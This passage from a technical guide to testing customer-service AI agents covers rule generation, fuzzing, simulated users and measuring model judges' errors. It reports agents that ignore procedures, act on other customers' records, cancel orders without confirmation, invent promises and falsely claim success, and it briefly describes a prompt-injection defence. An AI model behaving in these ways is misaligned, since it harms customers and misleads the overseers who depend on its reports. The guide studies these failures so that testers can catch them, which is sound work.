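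Xiao and colleagues also tested a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns. The general identifier rule would accept an account number planted this way, because it comes from an earlier result. ContrAgent blocks an action if its target came from a tool result, was not mentioned by the user and is not among the task's legitimate targets. In recorded runs by 22 models, this rule would have reduced the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of safe and unsafe behaviour, ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct.

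In the bad refund run, a scorer reports the breach after the money has gone, whereas a blocker rejects `issue_refund` and can tell the agent to ask for confirmation first. The agent then has to respond sensibly. In the healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a block. False alarms are also more serious in blocking, because they deny a customer a refund rather than waste a reviewer's time. The shop can limit that risk by scoring saved runs with a new rule before using it to block live ones.

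Blocking a call cannot make the agent do something later, such as send the message after a refund. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of any unfinished duties when the session ends, and marks the contract as failed if they remain unfinished.

### Grade the path or the result?

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. It has found such tests "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee, so it usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend checking intermediate steps because, they argue, a falling overall score doesn't show what went wrong. In their example, an agent is asked about the weather and fails the test if it doesn't search the web.

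The two positions differ less than they seem to. Anthropic's own example of a refund test requires an identity check, a refund of at most 100 dollars and a confirmation message, all within ten turns. Mullen and Gunderman warn against rigid sequences in complex tasks. The remaining disagreement is about which steps matter enough to require.

The usual matching modes are a crude way to answer that question. In Google's definitions, *exact* matching allows no missing, extra or reordered calls. *In-order* matching requires the expected calls in the expected order but allows other calls between them. *Any-order* matching requires only that the expected calls occur. The table applies the three modes to the tool names of whole runs, with the good run as the reference. The check in the last column requires only that the identity check and the confirmation come before the refund, and the refund before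 the message.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Necessary orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: the good run | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Valid: the customer gives a customer number, so the agent checks identity before it looks up the order | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Valid: the agent looks up the order again just before paying | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Faulty: the agent pays before it checks identity | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
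| Faulty: the agent pays without confirmation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Exact matching rejects two of the three valid runs, as expected from Anthropic's objection. Any-order matching accepts all three but also accepts both faulty runs. Checking only the necessary orderings judges all five correctly, because it lets the agent choose the order wherever the order makes no difference.

Some tools already support this approach. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) checks for required effects and a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps but not others. It accepts two or more interchangeable tools at 15.5% of its 4,651 checkpoints for tool effects. *AuditKIT* (2026) lets a reference list several valid routes, and can limit its comparison to the arguments that the reference names. The shop could then require the right order number and amount but allow any wording in the message.

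A test also has to ignore calls that the agent did not choose to make. Moore found that Google's agent software inserts its own call when a person has to approve an action. If that call stayed in the trace, the trace would not match a reference recorded from a run that needed no approval.

Path checks find faults that outcome checks miss, but the number they find depends on which rules the team includes. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found that 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench broke a procedural rule. But in a larger set of 140 traces, 449 of the 723 violations were of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, and breaking that rule often doesn't affect the outcome.

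Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude 3.7. It reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 59.6% of retail tasks and 36.0% of airline tasks, but there was no task on which it also followed every rule in all four. Without the rule about message format, it did both on 59% of retail tasks and 26% of airline tasks. That one rule accounted for almost the whole gap in retail, while a gap of 10 percentage points remained in airline.

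Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion* for a task completed in breach of procedure. The term fits a refund issued without confirmation much better than a message in the wrong format. The shop can ask what harm swapping two steps would cause before it makes their order a hard invariant. If nobody can name a harm, the rule should produce a warning at most.

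## Generate rules and test cases from the prompt and tool definitions

Writing the confirmation rule as a state machine took some thought, and most workflows have many such rules. A program can draft these rules and test cases from the prompt and tool definitions. The best evidence of how much a program can draft comes from AgenTest, a method Quan and colleagues published in October 2026.

### How AgenTest drafts rules

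AgenTest has a language model look for rules in three places. The first is the tool definitions, which contain limits on arguments and hints about the order of tool calls. If one tool returns a value that another needs, it may have to run first. A second check drops this requirement if the user could supply the value. In the refund workflow, a customer may supply the number that `check_identity` needs, so no rule should require `find_order` to run first.

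The second place is the prompt. Every rule drafted from it needs a supporting quotation. The program then has the model check each unquoted passage for missed rules. It also looks for tools that a rule should cover but doesn't mention. For example, a rule about confirming reservation updates may appear in a passage about baggage but also apply to flight changes.

The third is the model's general knowledge of business. For each tool, the model considers which arguments make sense, who should own the affected object, what state the object should be in, which steps should come first and how the agent should behave. It also considers combinations of calls, such as issuing several compensation certificates for one incident.

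The program merges duplicate rules, keeping the version from the most reliable source, and removes rules that don't apply. Each condition in a rule from general knowledge must correspond to a data field, a sentence of the prompt or a tool parameter, and code checks that this field, sentence or parameter exists. "All passengers must be eligible to travel on the selected flight" fails because nothing in the airline's data or prompt defines eligibility. In the shop, a rule that customers can return only unused items would also fail, because no field records whether an item has been used.

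Finally, the model splits each rule into scenarios. Each way of meeting the rule's condition gives one scenario in which the action is allowed, and each way of failing the whole condition gives one in which it is forbidden. The shop's approval rule allows a refund if the amount is at most 100 dollars or the approval field is set, which gives three scenarios:

| Given | When | Then |
|---|---|---|
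| The order cost 64 dollars | The customer asks for a full refund | The agent may issue it |
| The order cost 150 dollars and a supervisor has approved the refund | The customer asks for a full refund | The agent may issue it |
| The order cost 150 dollars and the approval field is empty | The customer asks for a full refund | The agent must not issue it |

Only the third case can expose an unapproved payment. A test that picked any order above 100 dollars might use the second case, which can't expose one.

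### From a rule to a test

To set up the third scenario, the model turns the "Given" part into conditions on the data, such as ⟨orders, price, >, 100⟩. Code checks that the table and field exist, then searches for an order that meets the conditions. If there is none, it changes an existing order. A rule goes untested if the database cannot hold the required state.

To test an ownership rule, AgenTest pairs one customer with an order that belongs to another. The simulated user knows the order number but none of the owner's private details. In one such case, Alice asked the agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent added it, left the database in a valid state and reported success, so an ordinary functional test would pass the run. A tester would have to think of sending the wrong customer, but AgenTest generates this case from the rule it has already drafted.

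By default, the simulated user is cooperative, giving facts when asked, confirming when asked and leaving when the agent finishes or refuses. AgenTest also has 67 strategies for making the conversation harder. In the shop, they might produce customers who:

- say "yes, go ahead" before the agent has stated the amount;
- ask for a refund on an order that costs 100.50 dollars, just over the limit;
- claim that a supervisor has already approved the refund;
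- ask about someone else's order.

A model chooses the strategies that suit each rule, and the program favours those that have already exposed faults.

The program sets its checks before the run begins, so the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. Code verifies arguments, states and the order of events. A model judge handles conditions that require reading the conversation, and it must quote the trace to support its verdict. If the quotation isn't in the trace, the check stays undecided. In the runs with cooperative users, code performed 85% of the checks.

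### What AgenTest found

Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, running each on two small models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. AgenTest drafted 483 rules, kept 369 after merging and filtering, and split those into 551 scenarios ("refined rules" in the paper). Two of the researchers judged each scenario, with a third settling disagreements, and found 88.0% correct.

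| Source | Refined rules | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | 68 | 100% |
| Prompt | 261 | 91.2% |
| General knowledge | 222 | 80.6% |

AgenTest could build tests for 504 of them. It ran each test once with a cooperative user and twice with a strategy, for 1,512 runs per model. The agents broke 89 different rules when run on DeepSeek and 121 when run on Qwen.

Cooperative users exposed only 6 of the 89 broken rules. Part of the difference comes from the number of runs, since the cooperative users had 504 and the full method had three times as many. But runs with a strategy also broke the rule under test more often, about 11% of the time compared with about 1.2% for cooperative runs. Choosing strategies at random exposed 84 broken rules, almost as many as favouring the successful ones. Most of the benefit therefore comes from varying the user's behaviour at all, which a team can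 do without the rest of the method.

About 60% of the runs that broke a rule left no sign of it in the final state. Some of these changed nothing in the database (42% of all rule-breaking runs on DeepSeek and 37% on Qwen). The others left the database in a state that an agent that followed the rules could also have produced, for example by changing a booking without an explicit yes. A scope check that also takes into account who made the request would catch some of these runs.

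Of the broken rules, 45 of 89 on DeepSeek and 44 of 121 on Qwen were not written down anywhere, including nearly all the cases of acting on another customer's records. The model is hardly to blame for these, and the remedy is to add the rule to the prompt or the tool. In other cases, the agent ignored a written rule, which is a reason to enforce it in code, or tried to follow it and got it wrong, which may call for clearer wording.

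For comparison, the researchers ran three other sets of tests on the same agents. The first was τ²-bench's own 278 handwritten tasks. The second came from IntellAgent, an open-source program that combines policies into test conversations and has a model judge them. The third was the set of tasks released with *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which a program derives from procedure manuals and tool definitions.

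| Tests | Rules broken on DeepSeek | Rules broken on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks | 5 | 8 |
| IntellAgent | 20 | 41 |
| MANTRA | 6 | 12 |
| All three together | 26 | 49 |
| AgenTest | 89 | 121 |

The conditions were not quite equal. IntellAgent could not run on the telecom agent. MANTRA's tasks consist of a single message with no simulated user, so the researchers could not count missing confirmations against the agent. They also counted broken rules using AgenTest's own list. Still, AgenTest's lead does not depend on its larger number of runs. In 278 runs on DeepSeek, it found about 20 broken rules, while the τ²-bench tasks found 5 in the same number of runs.

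### What AgenTest missed

The other methods found 20 broken rules on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that AgenTest had tested without seeing a violation. Most of these violations occurred in long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and then asking for compensation, whereas AgenTest tests one rule at a time. The shop should therefore add some longer tasks, such as a customer who wants a refund on the kettle, a delivery date for a toaster and a change of address.

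The violations AgenTest reports also need checking. When the researchers reviewed all the DeepSeek runs, they confirmed 161 of 195 reported violations, a precision of 82.6%. They confirmed 142 of 157 in runs that used a strategy, but only 19 of 38 in cooperative runs. AgenTest missed violations in only two runs.

These results come from two small models and one benchmark, and the reviewers were the people who built the method. A stronger model may break fewer rules. The strategies are also designed to provoke mistakes, so the results do not estimate how often a real customer would meet one. The method needs a resettable test environment with a known data structure, which some teams will have to build first.

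### What to look for in a generated rule

AgenTest drafted 551 refined rules for 45 tools, or about 12 per tool. At that rate, it would draft about 50 rules for the shop's four tools, and about six would be wrong. Reviewing 50 rules would take an afternoon at most, and the reviewer can use the 66 errors in the study to decide which rules to check most closely.

Thirty of the wrong rules had no support in their source. One, for example, refused post-office-box addresses, which a shop might plausibly do. Another 19 contradicted the prompt or a tool's documentation. One of these banned duplicate items, which the exchange tool explicitly allows. The other 17 left out a condition. About two-thirds of the errors came from general knowledge and none from the tool definitions, so a reviewer short of time should start with the rules that have no supporting quotation.

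Most wrong rules would cause false alarms, although 26 of the 66 caused none because AgenTest could not build a test for them. A missing condition can instead let a bad run pass. One rule allowed compensation for any gold member whose flight was cancelled or delayed, but the airline's policy requires the member to complain first. For each rule taken from the prompt, the reviewer should read the sentences around the quotation, where the exceptions usually are.

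An unsupported rule may still be good, as the ownership rule is. If the shop adopts one, the rule belongs in the prompt or the tool as well as in the tests.

AgentPex, the tool described in *Willful Disobedience*, avoids this decision by extracting only rules that the prompt or tool definitions state directly. If it finds none of a given kind, it returns an empty list. This restriction should produce fewer invented rules, but it would also exclude the ownership rule. Some of the rules it extracts correctly are as unimportant as the one about message format. In one airline run with a perfect benchmark score, AgentPex flagged the agent for saying that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", because the prompt forbids subjective comments.

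Anand and colleagues reduce review by having a model write two separate drafts for each scenario, one a set of checks on the trace and the other a formal description of the procedure in the manual. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then searches for sequences of calls that one draft accepts and the other rejects. In the refund workflow, the checks might forbid payment before the identity check while the procedure allows it. The solver would then produce a short sequence, `find_order` followed by `issue_refund`, which a reviewer can judge much more easily than two sets of formal rules. Their system tries to repair each disagreement and refers it to a person only if the repair fails. The solver won't detect an error if both drafts contain the same misreading of the manual.

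### Property-based testing and fuzzing

Software engineers have two older techniques for producing tests in bulk. In property-based testing, the tester states a property that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to find one that violates it. In fuzzing, a program sends many varied or malformed inputs and looks for failures.

Language models are now good at writing properties for ordinary software. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), the best agent found 83% of the bugs planted in 40 Python libraries, using properties it derived from the documentation. Different models missed different bugs, and the 16 combinations of model and prompt together found 99.5%, so it may be worth having a second model draft rules too. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports 65 new bugs, confirmed by maintainers, in programs including compilers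 and a database. In August 2026, Huo and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet built a comprehensive framework for handling variation between agent runs.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies fuzzing to multi-agent applications. The program reads the source code and drafts a specification of what each agent should do, which tools it may call, when each agent speaks and how the job ends. It then varies the user's request and the agents' descriptions and starting order, giving priority to variations that produce new behaviour. Reviewers found 61 of 64 parts of the specifications correct.

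In 16 open-source applications, FLARE found 56 failures that did not crash the program, plus 5 crashes. One application was supposed to analyse property listings in Rome but analysed Milan instead. In another, which makes short videos, the last agent could never end the job because the settings prevented any agent from taking two turns in a row. The three competing fuzzers, which could recognise only crashes, found between 2 and 6 each. FLARE's verdicts come from two model judges, and a failure that appears only after FLARE has changed an agent's description may not affect the application as shipped.

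A team may also need to test an agent whose prompt it cannot read, such as one it has bought. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester that uses only the chat window. The tester holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations and draws a graph of what the agent does after each kind of user action. It then tries awkward user actions at each point in the graph, such as confirming too early or insisting after a refusal.

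The tester found real faults in τ³-bench's service agents. A retail agent told a customer that two kettles differed in price by $7.01, when the difference was $8.01. Another time, it refused to discuss another customer's order but revealed that customer's user ID and part of the address. Of the faults the researchers planted, the tests caught an average of 28 out of 32 in the agents' prompts but only 17 out of 29 in their tools.

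The reports need checking here too. A separate auditor model with access to the source code accepted 150 alarms as real, but the researchers could confirm only 86 of them by hand. The published false-alarm rates of 1% to 7% rely on that auditor, so they are too low. The method also treats the agent's behaviour during exploration as correct, so if the agent quotes a wrong price then, that price becomes the expected answer.

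### Compare runs that should agree

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the results of two related runs should compare, so a team can test a workflow without knowing the right result of either run. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label.

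For agents, Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, compares the outcomes of the two runs and ignores differences in wording or in the steps taken. Three such relations suit the refund workflow:

| Change | What should stay the same | Fault it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "The kettle came broken and I want my money back" becomes "My kettle arrived smashed, please refund me" | One refund of 64 dollars for order 4417 | The agent reacts to particular words |
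| A customer who wants refunds on a kettle and a toaster mentions the toaster first | The same two refunds, in either order | The agent forgets the second request |
| The customer adds that it was raining when the parcel came | The same refund | The agent follows an irrelevant detail |

An agent that refunds everything would satisfy all three relations, so it helps to add one that requires the agent's behaviour to change. For example, if the tester raises the kettle's price to 164 dollars and leaves the approval field empty, the agent should no longer issue the refund.

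Bhardwaj suggests another relation, that shuffling the order of the tools in the prompt should not change the result of a task with a clear solution. This is even easier to automate because code can shuffle the tools for any workflow, without a model to rewrite the request.

In Gupta's experiments, changes to the wording, order and irrelevant details of requests lowered agents' success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, with 160 runs in each condition, and GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. These are old models, and the study used only 20 tasks. Each task also had a stored test of success, so the figures show how much the changes reduced success but not how many faults a team would find from the relations alone.

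When two runs are compared with each other instead of with a stored answer, they can differ by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with either wording. One run will succeed and the other fail in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, even though the wording has no effect, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a fault. Bhardwaj's solution is to measure how often the relation fails for the current version of a workflow and treat a clear rise in the next version as evidence of a regression. Like a comparison between versions, this method misses any fault that both runs share.

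Sometimes the relation is wrong. A model asked to add an irrelevant detail to the kettle request might write "it was a birthday present from my sister". The amount and the order number are unchanged, so the refund should be the same under the relation. But the sister may have placed the order, in which case the money should go back to her card. The agent would be right to stop and ask, but the test would count this as a failure. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) cites a study of nine software systems in which experts checked relations that ChatGPT had written. That study stressed the need for people to validate them. The safest option for the shop is to write a dozen harmless details once and reuse them.

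### How realistic simulated users are

AgenTest's results suggest that an agreeable simulated customer makes a weak test, as do studies that compare simulated users with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same role to 31 models. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

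The models playing customers made things easy by giving complete information early and rarely pushing back. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When GPT-5-mini's prompt described these differences, its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The people were acting out a script, so real customers may differ further.

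Participants' judgments of which runs had succeeded also differed from the benchmark's results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that τ-bench requires the final database to match a single correct version and the replies to contain certain text. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed this test to be successful. Some of these were probably reasonable alternatives that the benchmark did not allow for. Others may have only appeared successful, since participants could not see the database.

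A simulated user can also disobey its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent fixed and tried seven models as the simulated user on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A team that compares two versions of a workflow therefore has to use the same model and prompt for the simulated user in both.

In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked. One opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and then gave a phone number. This hardly affected the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in such runs because it had less to find out. In the refund workflow, a simulated customer who opens with the order number, the email address and "yes, I confirm" would bypass the steps the test is meant to check. Code can catch some of this, for instance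 by marking the test, rather than the agent, as failed if the customer confirms before the agent makes its offer, unless the test calls for an early yes.

Simulated customers also tend not to give up. In τ-bench, the simulated user is supposed to end the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it cannot abandon that goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with records of real purchases and found the distortion concentrated among people who did not end up buying.

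The shop needs some customers who say no, because a confirmation step only matters if a customer might refuse. Two of the faults that Lin and colleagues found involved such customers. One asked to cancel an $8,872 booking and withdrew the request in the next message, but the airline agent had already cancelled the booking without asking for confirmation. The other planned to withdraw the request when the retail agent asked for confirmation, but the agent cancelled the $360.55 order first and then said it could not undo the cancellation.

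## Decide when to use a model judge and measure its errors

A simulated customer who might refuse is only useful if the check distinguishes refusal from agreement. A search for "yes" is unreliable and misses replies such as "go on then". A model judge can interpret such replies, but it costs more than code, may give different verdicts on the same run, and makes mistakes that the shop has to measure.

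Anthropic therefore recommends using code for checks wherever possible. In its example of a refund test, the model judge checks only whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up.

### How to set up a judge

In the refund workflow, four questions need a judge:

| Question | What the judge needs | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer accept this refund? | The conversation up to the `issue_refund` call | No acceptance, or acceptance of a different amount |
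| Do the tool results support the agent's last message? | The message and every tool result | A fact or promise without a source |
| Was the explanation clear? | The whole conversation | A customer could not tell how much money is coming, or where |
| Did the agent have a good reason to refuse? | The prompt, the order record and the refusal | A refusal that no rule supports |

Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each question. With a single overall grade, a friendly explanation could make up for a missing confirmation. Anthropic also suggests allowing the answer "Unknown", so that a judge with too little information doesn't have to invent a verdict. The shop can then treat "Unknown" like the "Indeterminate" verdict in Song's behaviour contracts.

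The judge should also quote its evidence. For the first question, the instruction could require the exact words the customer used to accept 64 dollars for order 4417. Code then searches the trace for the quotation, as in AgenTest. This catches invented evidence but not misread evidence. If the judge mistook "Yes, it arrived broken" for acceptance, the search would still find the quotation.

### The trajectory-judge study

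*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests how much a judge's verdicts depend on what it reads and what it is told to check. It uses a simulated support desk much like the shop. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate, and then reply. The refund tool pays even if the agent skipped the eligibility check.

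A fixed script produced 100 correct runs. A program then copied correct runs, changed one step in each copy and replayed the altered calls so that later tool results matched the change. It made 50 copies for each of six kinds of fault. This gave 400 traces whose correct labels were known without anyone reading them.

Two judges used the same 14-billion-parameter model, qwen2.5:14b. One read only the request and the final reply, and was told that missing steps were not evidence of a fault. The other read the whole trace and was told to check each step against the procedure.

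Recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, can make a useless judge look good. Suppose the shop takes 100 good runs and removes the customer's confirmation from a copy of each, leaving the request and the last message unchanged. A judge that reads only the request and the last message flags 60 of the faulty copies, so its recall is 60%. But it also flags 60 of the good runs, because it receives the same input for both, so it does no better than flagging 60% of runs at random.

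Mohammadi's remedy is *paired discrimination*, the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs they came from:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the clean run flagged) ÷ all pairs

In the example, Δ is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. A perfect judge scores 1. Here are Mohammadi's results:

| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Δ | Step-checking judge: recall | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
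| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before acting | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| All faults | 61% | 0.16 | 86% | 0.83 |

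The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, and the step-checking judge flagged none. The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so no judge that reads only the request and reply could detect them. The reply-only judge flagged 76% of the runs with wrong amounts, but only because it tended to flag the clean versions of those runs too.

The judge's instructions matter as well as the evidence it sees. When Mohammadi gave the judge every step but asked only about the reply, Δ on the first four faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge still caught every wrong amount and every missing eligibility check, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

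Even the step-checking judge usually missed invented promises in the reply. It caught one of the four, a 10-euro voucher, in all 8 runs, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentioned, and the judge passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. Mohammadi did not test a separate judge for the reply, but this result is a good reason for the shop to ask its second question separately.

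The injected faults are simpler than real ones because each faulty run alters one step in a script of about six, whereas real agents make several related mistakes. When the same model drove the agent in 60 runs, a rule checker flagged 13, all for stopping too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops in the same round of tests. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. One model's results are also a poor guide to another's. A smaller model, llama3.1:8b, flagged 397 of the 400 traces, so it had 99% recall but could not tell faulty traces from correct ones.

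### Give the judge complete tool results

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the same method to agents that work with medical records, using 416 faulty traces and six judge models. Judges that read only the final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged. When given the tool calls but not their results, they flagged 39% of correct runs. Adding the results cut that to 7% and raised Δ by 0.39.

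Showing the judge the agent's own reasoning left overall discrimination about the same and lowered Δ by 0.18 for faults in which the agent misreported a value from the record. Those were the hardest faults in the study, and judges caught only about half of them. In 9 of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. The shop can avoid this by having the judge extract the amount promised in the message and using code to compare it with the amount paid.

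*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses the term "argument blindness" for a judge's failure to notice that an agent passed the wrong value to a tool. The paper defines ways to damage a trace to test for this, but it reports measurements only for judges of ordinary text. Ghafouri's results suggest that the problem depends on the judge. Six judges flagged an average of 93% of tenfold overdoses. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine, and the other five judges missed none.

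Missing text can also make a judge approve the wrong argument and reject the right one. Monitoring tools often shorten long tool results before a judge reads them. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 257 requests by moving the correct value into a list of eight entries. The judge received only the first 1,000 characters. In one version, these included the correct entry. In the other, the correct entry came after the cut, while a wrong entry stayed visible.

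Four judges had AUROC scores between 0.92 and nearly 1.00 when they could see the correct entry, where guessing scores 0.5. When that entry was cut, they scored between 0.40 and 0.49 and tended to rate the visible wrong value above the correct one. Three of the judges also received the full history, and all three scored at least 0.98 with it. If `find_order` returned a long list of a customer's orders, a judge that saw only a shortened copy might therefore reject a correct refund for order 4417 and approve an incorrect one for order 4471.

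If the history is too long for the judge, a second model can read all of it and write down the expected value and its source. In the same test, this raised the scores of all four judges to at least 0.98. The second model must not see the agent's value. When the judges instead received text found by searching the history for the agent's value, three of the four accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values.

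### Why confident closing statements mislead judges

An agent that says "Your refund has been processed" has usually processed it, so the wording is evidence of success, but it is misleading when the agent is wrong about what it did. Advani found that judges rated runs with such wording 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a 0-to-1 scale, whatever the outcome.

As a result, judges rate honest agents more harshly. Given two failed runs, one in which the agent falsely claimed success and one in which it admitted the failure, judges rated the honest run as the more likely failure 70–82% of the time. A team that used such a judge to choose between versions of an agent could end up with the one that hides its failures.

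Changing the prompt helped little. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64 without the closing message and 0.58 when it read the whole run. Asking it to go through the run turn by turn gave 0.59, and giving it the full task specification along with the trace gave 0.63.

Checking each step worked better in Mohammadi's study than in Advani's, probably because Mohammadi's judge compared a short trace with a short procedure, and most faults visibly broke that procedure. In Advani's longer conversations, an agent can follow a plausible series of steps and still leave the database wrong. Advani's judges are also older models, so current ones may do better, but a judge still can't detect a missing database row from a trace that reports success. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, also gives the judge the changes in the database. The refund shop can check those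 changes with code instead.

### Choosing a model and counting votes

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 judges, made from six methods and five models, on 931 runs by agents that operate phone apps. People had labelled each run as a success or a failure. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

A simple judge that read the request, the actions and up to 48 screenshots was never significantly less accurate than any of the more elaborate methods. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for the method that used the most.

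The models tended to make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five methods got wrong. Among these, judges using GPT-5-mini rejected 30 successes and accepted 18 failures, while those using Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected 7 successes and accepted 71 failures. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which matters to the shop because a permissive judge lets bad refunds through and a strict one wastes reviewers' time.

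Judges have other biases when they choose between two replies, for example from the old and new versions of a workflow. In KC's small test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same verdict for only 63% of English pairs when the order of the replies was swapped. The shop can present each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. The model also preferred a reply padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of English cases and 25% of Hindi ones. Wang and colleagues found no systematic leniency towards agents built on models related to the judge.

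Running the judge several times on the same trace helps less than one might expect. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples from the step-checking judge, which raised the time per trace from 10 to 30 seconds without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three samples had flagged the run.

Different models also share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was 89.61% accurate and the best single judge was 89.55% accurate. When judges debated, the group never did better than its strongest member.

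Votes are more useful for setting the balance between accepting failed runs and rejecting successful ones. When Wang and colleagues accepted a run if at least three of six methods approved it, 90.0% of accepted runs were real successes, and the panel accepted 93.3% of all successes. Requiring five approvals raised the first figure to 95.1% but cut the second to 67.4%.

Adding a different type of check brings a larger gain. In Ghafouri's study, a rule checker caught 71% of the injected faults, a majority vote of the six judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. Ghafouri used only clean runs that had passed the rule checker, so the study cannot show how many false alarms the combination would raise on ordinary runs.

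### Most alarms are false when bad runs are rare

Suppose 5% of the shop's runs are bad, and a judge catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 runs, the result is:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged runs are bad, or about 30%. In general, if b is the share of bad runs, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

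rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

If only 1% of runs are bad, the share of alarms that are correct falls to about 7%. With the original 5% of runs bad, perfect recall would raise the share to only 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%.

Judges whose error rates have been measured vary just as widely. If 5% of runs were faulty, 9% of the alarms from Mohammadi's reply-only judge would be correct, compared with 63% for Ghafouri's strongest judge. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, only 55% of its alarms would be correct.

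False alarms also distort the pass rate. The judge in the table passes 86.5% of runs, although 95% are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which in the symbols above is:

true success rate = (judge's pass rate + r − 1) ÷ (r − f)

Here that gives (0.865 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.95. If r equals f, the judge's verdicts contain no information about success, and the formula divides by zero. The shop has to estimate r and f from labelled runs. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled runs, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, however many other runs the judge grades. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so labelling more good runs would reduce it most.

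### A minimum procedure for adopting a judge

The shop can measure a ready-made judge in five steps:

1. **Collect good runs.** Take about 100 past runs that passed the code checks, and have a person confirm that they are good.
2. **Inject known faults.** Copy the runs and make one change in each copy, such as removing the confirmation, refunding another order or adding an unsupported promise. Replay the calls in the test environment so that the rest of the trace matches. Also make some harmless edits, such as reordering a call's arguments, to see whether the judge reacts to the editing itself.
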